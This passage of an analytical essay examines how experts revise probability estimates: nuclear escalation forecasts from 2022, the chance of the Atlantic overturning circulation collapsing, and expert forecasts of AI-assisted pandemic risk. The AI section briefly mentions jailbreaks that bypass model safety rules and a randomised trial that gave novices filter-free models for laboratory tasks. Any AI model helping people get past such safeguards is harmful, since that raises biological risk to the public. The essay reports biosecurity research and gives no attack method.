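The combined estimate did not show how much the eight forecasters disagreed. The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) reports that their answers spanned seven orders of magnitude, from 0.02% down to 0.000000005%. Samotsvety gave a slightly narrower range of 112.5 to 0.0001 micromorts, a factor of about a million. On those figures, the forecasters' estimates of the life expectancy lost by spending a month in London ranged from two days to a fraction of a second.

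The group combined the forecasts by taking the geometric mean of the odds, which for tiny probabilities is close to averaging their orders of magnitude. The geometric mean of 1, 10 and 100 micromorts is 10, while the ordinary mean is 37. A single very low forecast can greatly reduce a geometric mean. The result was 3.1 micromorts with all eight forecasts and 24 without the highest and lowest. Excluding those two raised the estimate almost eightfold, a larger change than any single step in the dispute with Scoblic produced.

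Doubt about the estimate also matters more than one might expect. In the discussion below Samotsvety's forecast, Lifland said there was perhaps a 25% chance that it was ten times too low and a 5% chance that it was a hundred times too low. Another commenter worked out what this meant. If there is a 75% chance that the estimate is right, a 20% chance that the risk is ten times higher and a 5% chance that it is a hundred times higher, the expected risk is

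0.75 × 1 + 0.20 × 10 + 0.05 × 100 = 7.75

times the published one. That is 186 micromorts, or 81 hours, enough to justify losing two working weeks. Lifland then decided he had been too unsure of the forecast, reduced the two chances to 10% and 0.5%, and concluded that the estimate should roughly double.

Specialists disagree at least as much. In 2024 the Carnegie Endowment asked 36 nuclear experts, country specialists and forecasters at three workshops how likely several hypothetical crises were to escalate from each level of violence to the next. For one crisis between the United States and China, their estimates of the chance of all-out nuclear war differed by twenty orders of magnitude. Multiplying probabilities over many steps helps produce such gaps. If one person gives each of five steps a 10% chance and another gives each 1%, their final estimates are one in 100,000 and one in ten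 billion. The organisers recommended that intelligence agencies show leaders the range of individual estimates behind any agreed figure, and that leaders ask their advisers which path to war they consider most likely.

### From a probability to an observable trigger

By autumn Ukraine was recapturing territory and Russia was making new nuclear threats. On 3 October Samotsvety (2022) published an update by seven forecasters, four of whom had taken part in March. They gave a 5.3% chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon in Ukraine within a month. If it did, they gave a 2.5% chance that nuclear conflict would spread beyond Ukraine within another month, and if that happened, a 14% chance that London would be hit within a month after that. Multiplying these gives about a 0.02% chance that all three would happen. They also gave a 16% chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon in Ukraine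 within a year.

The group said London's risk had roughly doubled, from 0.012% in March. But the March figure covered one month and the new one covered one to three months, so the monthly risk may not have risen. Sempere worried that such a large revision meant the March forecast had failed to allow for future bad news. His colleagues reasonably replied that the earlier forecast was only about an attack in March, which is a different event from an attack in October.

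Some of the first published figures were wrong. A reader noticed that a combined probability did not match the individual forecasts, and Sempere found that he had left out the last forecast. Samotsvety corrected the figures on 4 October and warned that, with so few forecasters, each had a large influence on the result. Another reader ran three consistency checks on the answers and found that four of the seven forecasters failed at least two. For instance, the group's direct estimate of the probability of an attack on London in October was 0.066%, three times the figure obtained by multiplying its estimates for the separate steps, even though those steps covered a longer period. Sempere said that the inconsistencies were partly a result of working fast.

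The forecasters converted their new estimate into a loss of 2 to 300 hours for someone who stayed in London throughout the period. That range is too wide to help much in deciding whether to move. They still thought most people would lose more by leaving, but considered the decision closer than in March. They also offered a simpler rule, which was to leave major cities if Russia used a tactical nuclear weapon in Ukraine. Samotsvety expected such an attack to multiply the risk about tenfold, but their own steps suggest nearly twentyfold, since the attack would turn a probability of 5.3% into a certainty.

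After such an attack, the remaining steps would put the probability of a strike on London at 0.36%. With the 78% death rate from March, someone who stayed would face about 2,800 micromorts, or an expected loss of seven weeks of life. The rule also reduces disagreement about what to do. If leaving for the whole period meant losing 100 hours, then on the same assumptions three of the seven individual forecasts justified leaving at once, and five justified leaving after a Russian nuclear attack. People who disagree about the probability can thus agree on an event that would make them leave, and can pack in advance.

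A plan to leave London once Russia uses a nuclear weapon in Ukraine does not protect against a strike that comes without that happening first. The forecasters put the chance of such a strike in October at 0.006%, compared with 0.02% for a strike that followed nuclear use in Ukraine. Roughly a quarter of the risk, or more, would therefore come without the agreed warning, for example from a launch caused by a false alarm. Many other people may choose the same trigger and crowd the roads. The plan also needs a rule for when to return, because two weeks away is very different from six months.

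### The US government's 50%

American officials had a much higher figure that autumn, which the journalist Bob Woodward revealed in his book *War* in October 2024. According to *US scrambled to urge Putin not to use nuclear weapons in Ukraine*, an Associated Press report on the book carried by ABC News, intelligence in late September 2022 pointed to a 50% chance that President Vladimir Putin would use tactical nuclear weapons if Ukrainian forces surrounded 30,000 Russian troops in the city of Kherson. The intelligence reportedly came from conversations inside the Kremlin.

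The book also describes the estimate as rising from 5% to 10% and then to 50%. It is unclear whether the two earlier figures were conditional on the same event as the 50%. If they were, the rise from 10% to 50% required a Bayes factor of 9. If the 10% was the overall risk, it and the 50% could both be right. For example, a 20% chance of encirclement, with a 50% chance of nuclear use if it happened and none otherwise, gives an overall risk of 10%.

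Later accounts often left out the condition about Kherson. *Why Russia is more likely to go nuclear in Ukraine* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2024) gives an unconditional 50% and calls it possibly a historic high, and *50% Chance Russia Would Use Nuclear Weapons in Ukraine* (2025), an entry in an online archive, does the same. Woodward contributed to the confusion. In a passage that TASS, the Russian news agency, quoted from CNN's extracts, he writes without mentioning the condition that the White House believed there was a 50% chance of Russia using a nuclear weapon.

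Other sources confirm the alarm but not the number. An unnamed US official told the Associated Press that intelligence reports at the time mentioned increased signs of possible nuclear use. *We know you are contemplating the use of tactical nuclear weapons* reports that William Burns, then director of the CIA, said in 2024 that there had been a "genuine risk" in the autumn of 2022. It also cites the journalist Jim Sciutto, whose sources said that from late summer onward the White House was preparing rigorously for a Russian strike.

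According to Woodward, President Biden responded by telling his national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, to let the Russians know what the United States would do, and by sending Putin a message about "catastrophic consequences". Lloyd Austin, the defence secretary, called his Russian counterpart on 21 October, and the unnamed official confirmed that the call was meant to warn against nuclear use. Biden also asked President Xi Jinping of China to help deter Putin, and in November the two leaders jointly stated that they opposed the use of nuclear weapons in Ukraine.

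Phone calls had little downside, so they would have been worth making at 5%. The risk estimate mattered more for choices with serious downsides. According to the Carnegie Endowment, Antony Blinken, then secretary of state, said in early 2025 that fear of nuclear use had contributed to American reluctance to give Ukraine long-range weapons, and that even a rise from 5% to 15% would be extremely serious. Whether a ten-point rise justifies withholding a weapon depends on how much of the rise the weapon would cause and on what Ukraine would lose without it, neither of which Blinken specified in that remark.

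### What the absence of a nuclear attack can show

Russia used no nuclear weapon. Its troops withdrew from Kherson in November 2022 before Ukrainian forces could surround them, so the condition for the 50% estimate was never met and nobody can say whether it was accurate. Unlike an asteroid, Putin could react to the warnings, and they may have changed his mind.

Even without these complications, the outcome would be weak evidence. If one adviser had put the unconditional chance of an attack at 50% and another at 5%, the absence of an attack would favour the second by a factor of only 1.9 (95% divided by 50%). It is even weaker evidence in the dispute over London. Scoblic's steps imply a monthly chance of an attack on the city of about 0.068%, compared with the forecasters' 0.012%. At that level of tension, it would take about 4,100 months without an attack, or more than 340 years, to favour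 the lower figure by a factor of ten.

In *Ukraine Post #8*, the blogger Zvi, who made his own estimate in 2022, wrote that scoring rules and bets are useless for such questions, and that saying "I was right" afterwards is meaningless. That is true of a strike on London, but forecasts of earlier steps in the chain are easier to check. Forecasters who repeatedly estimate the chance of border clashes, nuclear alerts or conventional wars can learn whether events they give a 5% chance happen about 5% of the time. They would still have to guess what follows the first nuclear explosion, the step on which Scoblic and the forecasters disagreed most.

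### Experts and generalists on the risk to 2045

The difference between specialists and generalists appeared again when the Forecasting Research Institute (2024) ran a larger survey with the Open Nuclear Network. Nuclear experts and superforecasters (generalists chosen for their accuracy on resolved questions) estimated the probability of a nuclear catastrophe killing more than ten million people by 2045. *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, a summary of the results, gives about 5% for the experts, 1% for the superforecasters and 10% for the general public. Spread evenly over 21 years, these are about 0.24%, 0.05% and 0.5% a year.

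*What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk?* covers an earlier tournament in which the gap between experts and superforecasters was narrower. The median probability of nuclear catastrophe by 2100 was 8% among experts and 4% among superforecasters. At the Carnegie Endowment's workshops, participants' estimates showed no relation to their fields, but the answers were so scattered that only a very strong relation would have been visible.

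The fivefold gap between the experts' and the superforecasters' estimates need not change policy. A measure that removed a tenth of the risk to 2045 would save at least 50,000 lives in expectation on the experts' estimate and 10,000 on the superforecasters', so a cheap measure is worth taking on either. Governments would gain more from learning whether the measure does remove a tenth of the risk than from learning which estimate is right.

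In *U.S.-China Nuclear Escalation Risk*, Hu, Kamel and Story (2026) asked forecasters for the probability of a nuclear exchange between the two countries by 2030. The forecasters put it at 1.3% overall, 3.4% if the United States deploys nuclear weapons in the Indo-Pacific region, and 1.1% if it does not. These figures imply a probability of about 9% that the deployment will happen. The deployment may account for only part of the 2.3-percentage-point difference, because the United States would be more likely to deploy the weapons when relations with China had already worsened, which would itself raise the risk.

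## The Atlantic overturning circulation: a climate scientist's revised odds of collapse

Oceanographers have dozens of models of the Atlantic, but their results differ on whether its main system of currents, the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation (AMOC), will collapse. The AMOC carries warm, salty water north from the tropics. In the far north the water loses heat to the air, grows denser, sinks and returns south at depth. If the circulation weakens, it brings less salt north, so the surface water there becomes less dense and sinks less, which weakens the circulation further. Beyond a tipping point, this feedback would continue even if the climate stopped warming.

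A collapse could cool Europe by about 5°C and disrupt the monsoons of West Africa and South Asia, according to *AMOC Risks Running AMOK*, Fletcher's (2026) report from the COP31 climate conference. Live Science's *'Nations need to prepare now'* reports that it would also cut the land available for growing wheat and maize by more than half. If emissions stay high, greenhouse warming might outweigh the cooling.

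### From "a few percent" to "50/50"

Stefan Rahmstorf, of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, has studied the Atlantic overturning circulation (AMOC) for 35 years. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) had judged a collapse this century "very unlikely", which in its usage means a probability below 10%. Rahmstorf wrote on the blog RealClimate in July 2023 that this did not reassure him, because he thought society should be able to rule out such a disaster with 99.9% probability. In an October 2024 interview, reprinted in World Energy Data's *‘We don’t know where the tipping point is’*, he said that several new studies had changed his assessment.

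CleanTechnica's *Risk of Atlantic current collapsing much higher than previously expected* (2025) quotes the climate scientist as saying he once put the chance of a collapse caused by global warming at "less than 10%". In August 2025 he told the Guardian that even with emissions low enough to meet the Paris agreement, it now looked "more like 25%". In an April 2026 interview that appears in The Irish Times' *Scientists sound alarm as Atlantic current system much more likely to collapse* (2026), he recalled the old figure as "maybe 5 per cent" and gave the new one as "more than 50 per cent". In November he told CBS News, in *The AMOC ocean current could collapse*, that for 30 years he had considered the risk of crossing the tipping point "a few percent" but had revised it to "50/50".

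Only the 25% estimate among the new figures is given for a specified emissions path. Some of the figures are for a collapse or shutdown, while others are for crossing a tipping point. Rahmstorf was more specific at COP31, where he gave a probability of about 50% or higher that the system will cross a critical threshold this century. The text of UA.News' *AMOC collapse risk may reach 50%, scientist says* reports this correctly, but the headline refers to collapse instead of crossing the threshold.

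The strength of evidence needed to raise the estimate to 50% depends on the scientist's starting estimate. It takes a Bayes factor of 9 from 10%, 19 from 5% and about 32 from 3%. By the p/q limit (here 5% divided by 50%), a forecaster who starts at 5% has at most a one-in-ten chance of ever reaching 50%.

### Warning signs in the observations

A system close to a tipping point recovers more slowly from disturbances, so its fluctuations grow larger and last longer. In 2023 Peter and Susanne Ditlevsen, of the University of Copenhagen, looked for this pattern in the AMOC. Continuous measurements of the current began only in 2004, so they used North Atlantic surface temperatures from 1870 to 2020 instead. According to ChemistryViews, they estimated that the AMOC will collapse around mid-century, with a range of 2025 to 2095, if emissions continue as now. They could not rule out that the collapse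 would be only partial. In RealClimate's *The AMOC*, Rahmstorf describes the same result as passing a tipping point this century, which would happen before the collapse itself.

The Ditlevsens' method assumes that a tipping point lies ahead and estimates when the system will reach it. Their range of dates depends on that assumption and does little to show whether the tipping point exists. In June 2026, 61 specialists met to discuss the circulation. *Collapse of the Atlantic Ocean circulation* (MacGilchrist, Frajka-Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports broad agreement that statistics like the Ditlevsens' are "not yet fit for purpose" in the real world, partly because they can raise false alarms.

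In 2024, René van Westen and colleagues proposed an indicator with a clearer physical meaning: the amount of fresh water the circulation carries across the southern edge of the Atlantic. They slowly added fresh water to the North Atlantic in a climate model until the circulation collapsed, and found that this amount reached a minimum before the collapse. Observations suggested to them that the real ocean is heading the same way. Until then, according to *Probability Estimates of a 21st Century AMOC Collapse* (2024), estimates of the probability had relied on simple conceptual models and on statistics from indirect records.

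This indicator comes from experiments that add fresh water to the ocean. MacGilchrist and colleagues write that such experiments often use more water than Greenland's ice could realistically supply, and that warmer air, which stops the ocean from losing heat, may be the likelier cause of a decline. An indicator found in a collapse caused by fresh water may not work for one caused by warmer air. It still adds some evidence, but much less than a Bayes factor of 19 would imply.

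### Model runs that continue after 2100

The best evidence for a large revision came in August 2025 from *Shutdown of northern Atlantic overturning after 2100 following deep mixing collapse*, by Drijfhout, Angevaare and colleagues, including Rahmstorf. Most climate simulations end in 2100, but the team analysed the few that modellers had continued to 2300 or 2500. In these models, the circulation carried 14 to 26 sverdrups (million cubic metres of water per second) in the late twentieth century. They count the northern circulation as shut down when the flow at its former depth falls below 6 sverdrups and almost nothing moves north beneath the surface layer.

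The circulation shut down in all nine models with high emissions and in two of nine with low emissions. Whatever the emissions, a shutdown followed in every extended run where the circulation had fallen below about 10 sverdrups by 2100. Drijfhout and his co-authors therefore counted any model that stops in 2100 as heading for a shutdown if its circulation was below 10 sverdrups by then. The table compares their results with a 2019 IPCC assessment that Rahmstorf had quoted in his 2023 post.

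| Emissions | Extended runs that shut down | Share of all models heading for shutdown by 2300 | IPCC in 2019: collapse by 2300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 9 of 9 | 70% | About as likely as not (33–66%) |
| Intermediate | 2 of 14 in one model, 0 of 5 in another | 37% | Very unlikely (under 10%) |
| Low | 2 of 9 | 25% | Very unlikely (under 10%) |

The original article's conclusion gave the shares as 67%, 30% and 21%, which did not match its results section. A month later, Drijfhout changed them to the figures above in a *Corrigendum* (2025).

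In the models, the decline begins when water in the far north stops mixing deeply, often within the next decade or two. This is why Rahmstorf told the Guardian that the tipping point is probably 10 to 20 years away. Measurements show shallower mixing over the past five to ten years, but Drijfhout and colleagues say this could be natural variation.

### Why 70% of the models is not a probability of 70%

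Under high emissions, the circulation fell below 10 sverdrups in 57% of the models whose runs stop in 2100. Adding the nine models that shut down in extended runs brings the share to 70%, which fits a count of 21 models out of 30. All 30 models are attempts to describe the same Atlantic, some better than others, and modelling centres borrow components from one another, so several models can share a mistake. The 70% therefore can't be read as the odds of collapse in the way that 21 deaths among 30 similar patients would give a fair first estimate of the next patient's risk.

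Estimating a probability requires judging how far to trust each model. Giving the nine models that keep their circulation twice the weight of the 21 that lose it yields a probability of 21/(21 + 18), or 54%. Giving them half the weight yields 82%. An error common to all the models could move the figure further. Most of them leave out the growing flow of meltwater from Greenland, and many have errors in salinity that make the circulation too stable. But they also seem too sensitive to changes in air pollution, which may exaggerate the circulation's decline. Drijfhout and his co-authors conclude that nobody can be certain whether the models' errors make the estimated risk too high or too low.

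Each share also applies to a single emissions path, but "50/50" is not tied to any path. If only the high and intermediate paths were possible, an overall chance of 50% would require a probability of about 40% for the high path. Including the low path would require a higher probability for the high path, which climate researchers usually treat as a worst case.

In April 2026 Valentin Portmann and colleagues gave more weight to models that agree with the observed temperature and saltiness of the Atlantic's surface. The average model had projected that the circulation would weaken by about 32% by 2100. The new estimate for intermediate emissions was 51%, give or take 8 points, according to ClimateTippingPoints.info's *News Explainer* (2026). For low emissions it was 19.5%, give or take 25 points.

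Portmann's result supports the pessimistic models, but it estimates the current's strength, and inferring a collapse from that requires a threshold such as the 10-sverdrup rule. A weakening of 51% would leave between 7 and 13 sverdrups, depending on the model's starting value, so the current would fall below the threshold in some models but not in others. The Irish Times nevertheless called a slowdown of this size almost certain to end in collapse. blue News' *Atlantic current could collapse sooner* misattributed to the study Rahmstorf's personal estimate that the odds of collapse are more than 50%. It also said that future emissions matter less than expected, although the study projected far less weakening under low emissions.

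Laura Jackson, an AMOC specialist at Britain's Met Office, told Live Science that it is still unclear which projections are most likely. Portmann's study and the extended runs draw on the same generation of models, so their Bayes factors cannot simply be multiplied.

### How much of the rise comes from a changed question

The IPCC's 2021 report stated with medium confidence that the AMOC will not collapse abruptly before 2100. The IPCC calls a change abrupt if it takes less than 30 years. According to a press release from PIK, Rahmstorf's institute, a shutdown in the models takes 50 to 100 years from the tipping point. The circulation could therefore pass its tipping point in 2045 and shut down in 2120, and the IPCC's statement would still be correct.

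The delay between crossing the tipping point and a complete shutdown has a large effect on the probability of a shutdown by 2100. Suppose there is a 50% chance of crossing the tipping point between 2026 and 2100, spread evenly over those 75 years, and that a shutdown takes 50 years. Only a crossing by 2050 would then lead to a complete shutdown by 2100. The years from 2026 to 2050 are a third of the period, so the probability of a shutdown this century is about 17%. If a shutdown takes more than 75 years, the probability is zero.

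If Rahmstorf's old 5% referred to a completed collapse this century, the comparable new figure is at most about 17% on these assumptions. New evidence would then have contributed a Bayes factor of about 4, and the change of question would account for the rest of the 19-fold rise in the odds. If the 5% already referred to crossing the tipping point, as he told CBS News, new evidence has to account for the whole rise. His earlier statements don't settle which he meant. The IPCC text he quoted in 2023 is about a collapse this century, but in 2024 he described the IPCC's view as a probability below 10% of crossing the tipping point this century.

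The estimates in the table can be compared over the same time horizon. In 2019, the IPCC already considered a collapse by 2300 about as likely as not under high emissions. Raising that probability to 70% takes a Bayes factor between 1.2 and 4.7. For low emissions, going from under 10% to 25% takes a factor of at least 3, and for intermediate emissions the factor is at least 5. These comparisons are rough because they treat shares of models as probabilities and assume that "collapse" and "shutdown" mean the same thing. They suggest that the most important new finding in 2025 was the risk under low and intermediate emissions, and that much of the difference between "a few percent" and the high-emission 70% comes from looking beyond 2100.

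### A collapse that some scientists would not call a collapse

In February 2025 Jonathan Baker of the Met Office and colleagues published a study in *Nature* that seemed to suggest the opposite. They used climate models to simulate extreme warming or very large additions of fresh water. The AMOC weakened by 20% to 80% but did not stop completely in any model, because winds over the Southern Ocean kept drawing deep water to the surface. The Guardian reported this result in *Total collapse of vital Atlantic currents unlikely this century*.

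Stefan Rahmstorf (2025), in *How will media report on this new AMOC study?*, blamed confusing messages in the paper's title and in press releases. The two groups disagree more about what to call a collapse than about what happens in the ocean. Drijfhout and his co-authors also find that some flow survives, and they call this consistent with Baker's results. But the surviving shallow current would make little difference to European farmers, because in the shutdown runs the remaining circulation carries only 20% to 40% as much heat north at Florida's latitude as it does today, and the ocean north of 45 degrees gives off less than a fifth of its present heat.

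Baker's study is therefore good evidence against a complete standstill, but weak evidence against the event that Rahmstorf fears. He made a similar point in reply to the IPCC's finding, telling CBS News that even if the circulation does not shut down fully by 2100, it may by then have lost more than half its strength.

### The evidence of 2026

Research published since the spring has not resolved the specialists' disagreements. Those at the June workshop agreed that the AMOC will weaken, but not on whether it can tip under realistic emissions. They disagreed most about whether it has already weakened. Caesar (2026), in *The AMOC is weakening*, argues that several lines of evidence taken together strongly support a slowdown. Participants at the workshop agreed that about 20 years of direct measurements are not enough to separate the effect of warming from natural variation. They also considered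 the evidence for total collapses in the distant past weaker than scientists had once thought.

In July, Phil Holden of the Open University and colleagues released a study, not yet peer reviewed, on whether the circulation has already passed its tipping point. From 21 simulations, they estimated a 10% chance that collapse is already unavoidable if Greenland melts slowly, and 23% with more realistic melting. Under the worst emissions path, the figure rises to 80% by 2100. tportal's *Zbogom blagoj europskoj klimi*, a Croatian report, adds that the simulated collapses came 84 years after the tipping point on average, and in about 2060 at the earliest, but it has a subheading stating that collapse is already inevitable. Baker called the study valuable but pointed to the limits of relying on a single model.

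A Danish study from October simulated warming of up to 10°C followed by cooling. Robson's *AMOC of the week*, in a climate-sceptic newsletter, uses the study to mock the whole field, but quotes its abstract accurately enough to be useful. The AMOC reached states that count as collapsed, but these "do not represent dynamical tipping in this model", and the circulation could recover when the climate cooled. If the real ocean behaves like this, the probability of crossing a tipping point is zero, but the probability of a collapse that lasts as long as the heat does may still be high.

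Researchers at Utrecht University reported in September that the danger may depend on how fast the Earth warms rather than on a fixed temperature, according to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Just Found a Hidden Factor That Could Trigger an Atlantic Ocean* (2026). If so, an estimate would need to specify the pace of warming as well as its final level. A 50% chance of crossing a tipping point this century is a defensible personal judgement on the evidence to date, but no study has established it.

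### How the warning entered policy

In 2024, Rahmstorf and 43 other scientists sent an open letter to the Nordic Council of Ministers. They wrote that earlier research had underestimated the risk, and urged governments to prepare for a collapse and try to prevent it. Iceland classified a possible collapse as a national security risk in 2025. At COP31, its climate minister, Jóhann Jóhannsson, said the government was concerned because of the possible effects on food, energy, infrastructure, shipping and fisheries. He could have given the same reason if the estimated odds of collapse were 5%, because it depends on how much damage a collapse would do.

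Crisis planners have also prepared for a possible collapse without using a probability estimate. In an exercise held in five cities, officials and security experts worked through an imaginary European cold spell in the winter of 2030–31. Laurie Laybourn, whose organisation helped run it, justified the scenario by saying "we cannot rule out a tipping point" (Common Dreams' *Experts Who War-Gamed Ocean Current System Collapse*).

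Rahmstorf argues that the exact figure hardly matters. In 2025 he conceded that his numbers were "not very certain", but said that even a 10% chance of collapse would be far too high. In 2023 he had set the acceptable limit at 0.1%. Probabilities of 5%, 25% and 50% are all at least 50 times that limit, so his revision could not change his view that governments must act.

However, governments cannot use a limit of 0.1% to choose between actions. On Holden's estimates, the unavoidable risk is already at least a hundred times greater, so no cut in emissions would bring it below the limit. The break-even rule depends instead on how much each measure reduces the risk. If the shares in the table are treated as probabilities, switching from high to low emissions lowers the risk by 45 percentage points, and switching from intermediate to low emissions lowers it by 12. The IPCC's 2019 figures already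 implied a reduction of 23 to 66 points for the first switch and at most 10 for the second. The case for cutting emissions has therefore changed much less than the headline probability.

The decision depends even less on the estimate when a policy has other benefits. Cutting soot would slow the melting of Arctic ice and also prevent deaths from air pollution, so it is worthwhile at any of these probabilities. According to KU's *Atlantin merivirrat heikkenevät oletettua voimakkaammin*, the Finnish oceanographer Aleksi Nummelin made the same point about climate policy in general, which there are many other strong reasons to pursue.

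The value of preparation, by contrast, depends on the risk that remains after emissions fall. On the low path, the estimate of that risk rose from under 10% to 25%. Suppose that food reserves, stronger power grids and better heating would avert a fifth of the damage from a collapse. They are then worth up to 1% of that damage if the probability of collapse is 5%, up to 5% if it is 25%, and up to 10% if it is 50%. Cheap preparations make sense at all three probabilities, but whether the expensive ones are worth paying for depends on the revision. The date of a shutdown matters just as much, since a heating system built in 2030 will have worn out before a shutdown in 2120.

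*The Probability of an AMOC Collapse Onset in the Twenty-First Century* describes reliable estimates as crucial for policymakers, and they would be crucial to one Nordic proposal. In 2026, Nummelin and other researchers recommended that governments tighten their emission targets as the risk of collapse grows. They also recommended a monitoring and warning system and the inclusion of the AMOC in security planning. Tying targets to risk would require an agreed definition of the event, an agreed time horizon, and someone to publish the estimate. Asteroid monitoring has all three, but the specialists at the June workshop could not agree on whether to adopt a strict definition of "collapse".

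## AI-assisted pandemics: a revision that experts stated in advance

Stefan Rahmstorf raised his estimate of the risk of an Atlantic collapse as new studies came out, and explained the change afterwards. In a study of biological risk released in 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked specialists to state their revisions in advance. It asked how far they would raise their estimate if a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, achieved a particular test score.

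The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports a survey of 46 experts in biosecurity or laboratory biology and 22 generalist forecasters with strong records. They estimated the probability that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028, and the experts' median estimate was 0.3%. The respondents then gave new estimates for thirteen hypothetical advances in AI. Assuming that a model matched the top team of experts on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about laboratory problems, this median rose to 1.5%. Some of the other advances raised it by a similar amount, and the generalists' answers resembled the experts'.

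In a separate scenario, where AI had enabled half of all non-experts to synthesise influenza, the study's median expert put the risk at 1.25%. That estimate fell to 0.4% if developers kept control of their models and prevented jailbreaks (prompts that bypass a model's safety rules), and if the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to check their customers and orders. These safeguards therefore lower the risk by 0.85 percentage points, which would save at least 850 lives in expectation in 2028. The study's 1.5% estimate is not the baseline for this comparison, and subtracting 0.4% from it would give 1,100 lives, nearly a third too many.

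### Why it helps to state a revision first

A forecaster who explains a revision afterwards can choose which evidence to mention and how much weight to give it. She may sincerely believe that the evidence changed her mind when a persuasive colleague did. The experts in the 2025 study said in advance that their estimate would rise from 0.3% to 1.5% if a model matched the virologists, without knowing when or whether that would happen. This revision implies a Bayes factor of about 5. Both estimates came from the same panel and covered the same event and year, so a change in one of these cannot explain the rise.

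Outsiders can also check the two numbers against each other. Under the p/q limit, someone who puts the overall risk at 0.3% and the risk after a given test result at 1.5% can give that result at most a 20% chance. The experts' answers are consistent with this, because the 1.5% was for testing in the first quarter of 2026 and most of them thought models would reach such abilities between 2030 and 2040. An expert who gave the result a 5% chance would put the risk without it at about 0.24%. The check is loose because the two medians may come from different people.

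Hypothetical questions have weaknesses of their own. A respondent answering thirteen of them may give each one little thought, and asking how much an advance would change the risk implies that it would change it. Respondents also have to imagine how the advance would happen, and their answers may no longer apply if it happens another way.

### A test of laboratory troubleshooting

SecureBio, a pandemic-prevention organisation, built the Virology Capabilities Test because many science tests for AI resemble exams, while laboratory work depends on knowing what to do when an experiment fails. According to *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, 68 virologists contributed more than 500 questions from their own experience. Each question describes an experiment, often with a picture, and asks what went wrong or what to do next. Other experts reviewed the questions, and SecureBio removed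 any that non-experts could answer with a web search, which left 322. It also excluded a small amount of material it considered too hazardous.

Virologists averaged 22.1% on test questions from the fields they knew best. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% on the whole test and did better than 94% of the virologists on the questions matched to their expertise. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, released in February 2024, had already beaten the median virologist, but SecureBio didn't discover this until about a year later.

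These results are better evidence of the gap between models and people than of the models' reliability. o3 got more than half of the questions wrong and beat the virologists partly because they did so badly. Each answer key reflects the consensus of a few virologists. SecureBio concluded that individual experts reach this consensus less often than it had expected, while the leading models are surprisingly good at reaching it, perhaps because they have learned from the writings of the whole field.

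Developers still report scores on the test, which has since shrunk to 279 questions. *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) ranks its model among the best on the text-only questions, but cautions that the test measures "risk-relevant virology knowledge rather than end-to-end biological misuse capability".

### Whether a model met the condition

Members of a team can correct each other, so beating 94% of individual virologists does not show that a model can match the top team. The institute therefore worked with SecureBio on a separate comparison and found that o3 matched a group of top-performing virologists. The study, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, concludes that LLMs had already crossed the threshold, though the median respondent had not expected this until after 2030.

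The institute words the condition in two ways. Its main text says a model must match the top team, while a chart caption says it must outperform the best of five teams, so a tie would satisfy only the first wording. For the 1.5% estimate, experts also assumed a test in early 2026, whereas o3's result is from April 2025. This matters little, since developers had released stronger models by 2026. The institute concluded that o3 met the condition, and neither difference is a strong reason to disagree.

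It is less certain that the experts' answer still applied. The study's two estimates are both for 2028, one with the test result and one without, so they do not show a change from one year to the next. Perrigo (2025), in TIME's *In the Loop* column, wrote that advances in AI might have raised the chance of a pandemic of human origin fivefold within a year. Drawing that conclusion from the two estimates requires assuming that the experts would stand by 1.5% now that a model had matched the virologists at least five years before the experts expected.

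Such a surprise can mean that AI is advancing faster than the experts thought, which should worry them. It can also mean that the test is easier to pass than they thought, or a weaker sign of danger. If the experts had known how low the virologists' scores were, they might have given a Bayes factor below 5.

### Novices in a laboratory

In the summer of 2025 the nonprofit Active Site tested more directly whether LLMs help people do laboratory work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, report a randomised trial with 153 people who had almost no laboratory experience. Of these, 77 could use LLMs and the internet, and 76 could use only the internet. They worked alone for eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, on tasks that together model the construction of a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were to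 keep human cells alive, assemble pieces of DNA and produce a type of virus that biologists use to carry genes into cells.

The LLM group had the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, including o3, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Everyone received safety training and a four-hour lesson in using LLMs, but nobody taught them any biology. The staff who assessed their samples did not know which group each came from.

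Four of the 77 people with LLMs completed all three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%). With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The result can also be assessed with a Bayes factor, using the underlying success rate that best fits each hypothesis. The counts are about 2.6 times as likely if LLMs made no difference as if they doubled the success rate, and about 39 times as likely as if they raised it fivefold. The trial is therefore weak evidence against a modest benefit and strong evidence against a very large one.

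Other results point to a modest benefit. In the cell task, 68.8% of the LLM group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, and did so about six days sooner. When the researchers divided the later tasks into 22 steps, the LLM group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. The researchers also combined all the tasks in one statistical model and estimated that LLMs multiply a novice's chance of completing a typical task by about 1.4 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). They planned this analysis only after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main outcome, which they had registered in advance.

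The participants' records help explain why a model that rivals virologists on written tests helped beginners so little. The LLMs gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but often got DNA sequences and reagents wrong when people asked for help assembling DNA. Novices often could not spot these mistakes, though a virologist might have. Forty percent of the LLM group never uploaded a picture, although judging a culture is partly a visual skill. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single LLM. Between the second week and the eighth, the LLM group's faith in the models declined, while people without them became more convinced that they were missing out.

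The trial's work was easier than an attacker's in some ways, because Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some tasks and did not ask anyone to combine them into one project. It was harder in others, because an attacker could take longer than eight weeks and use models released since the trial. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst that the most advanced models could do.

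### What is left of the 1.5%

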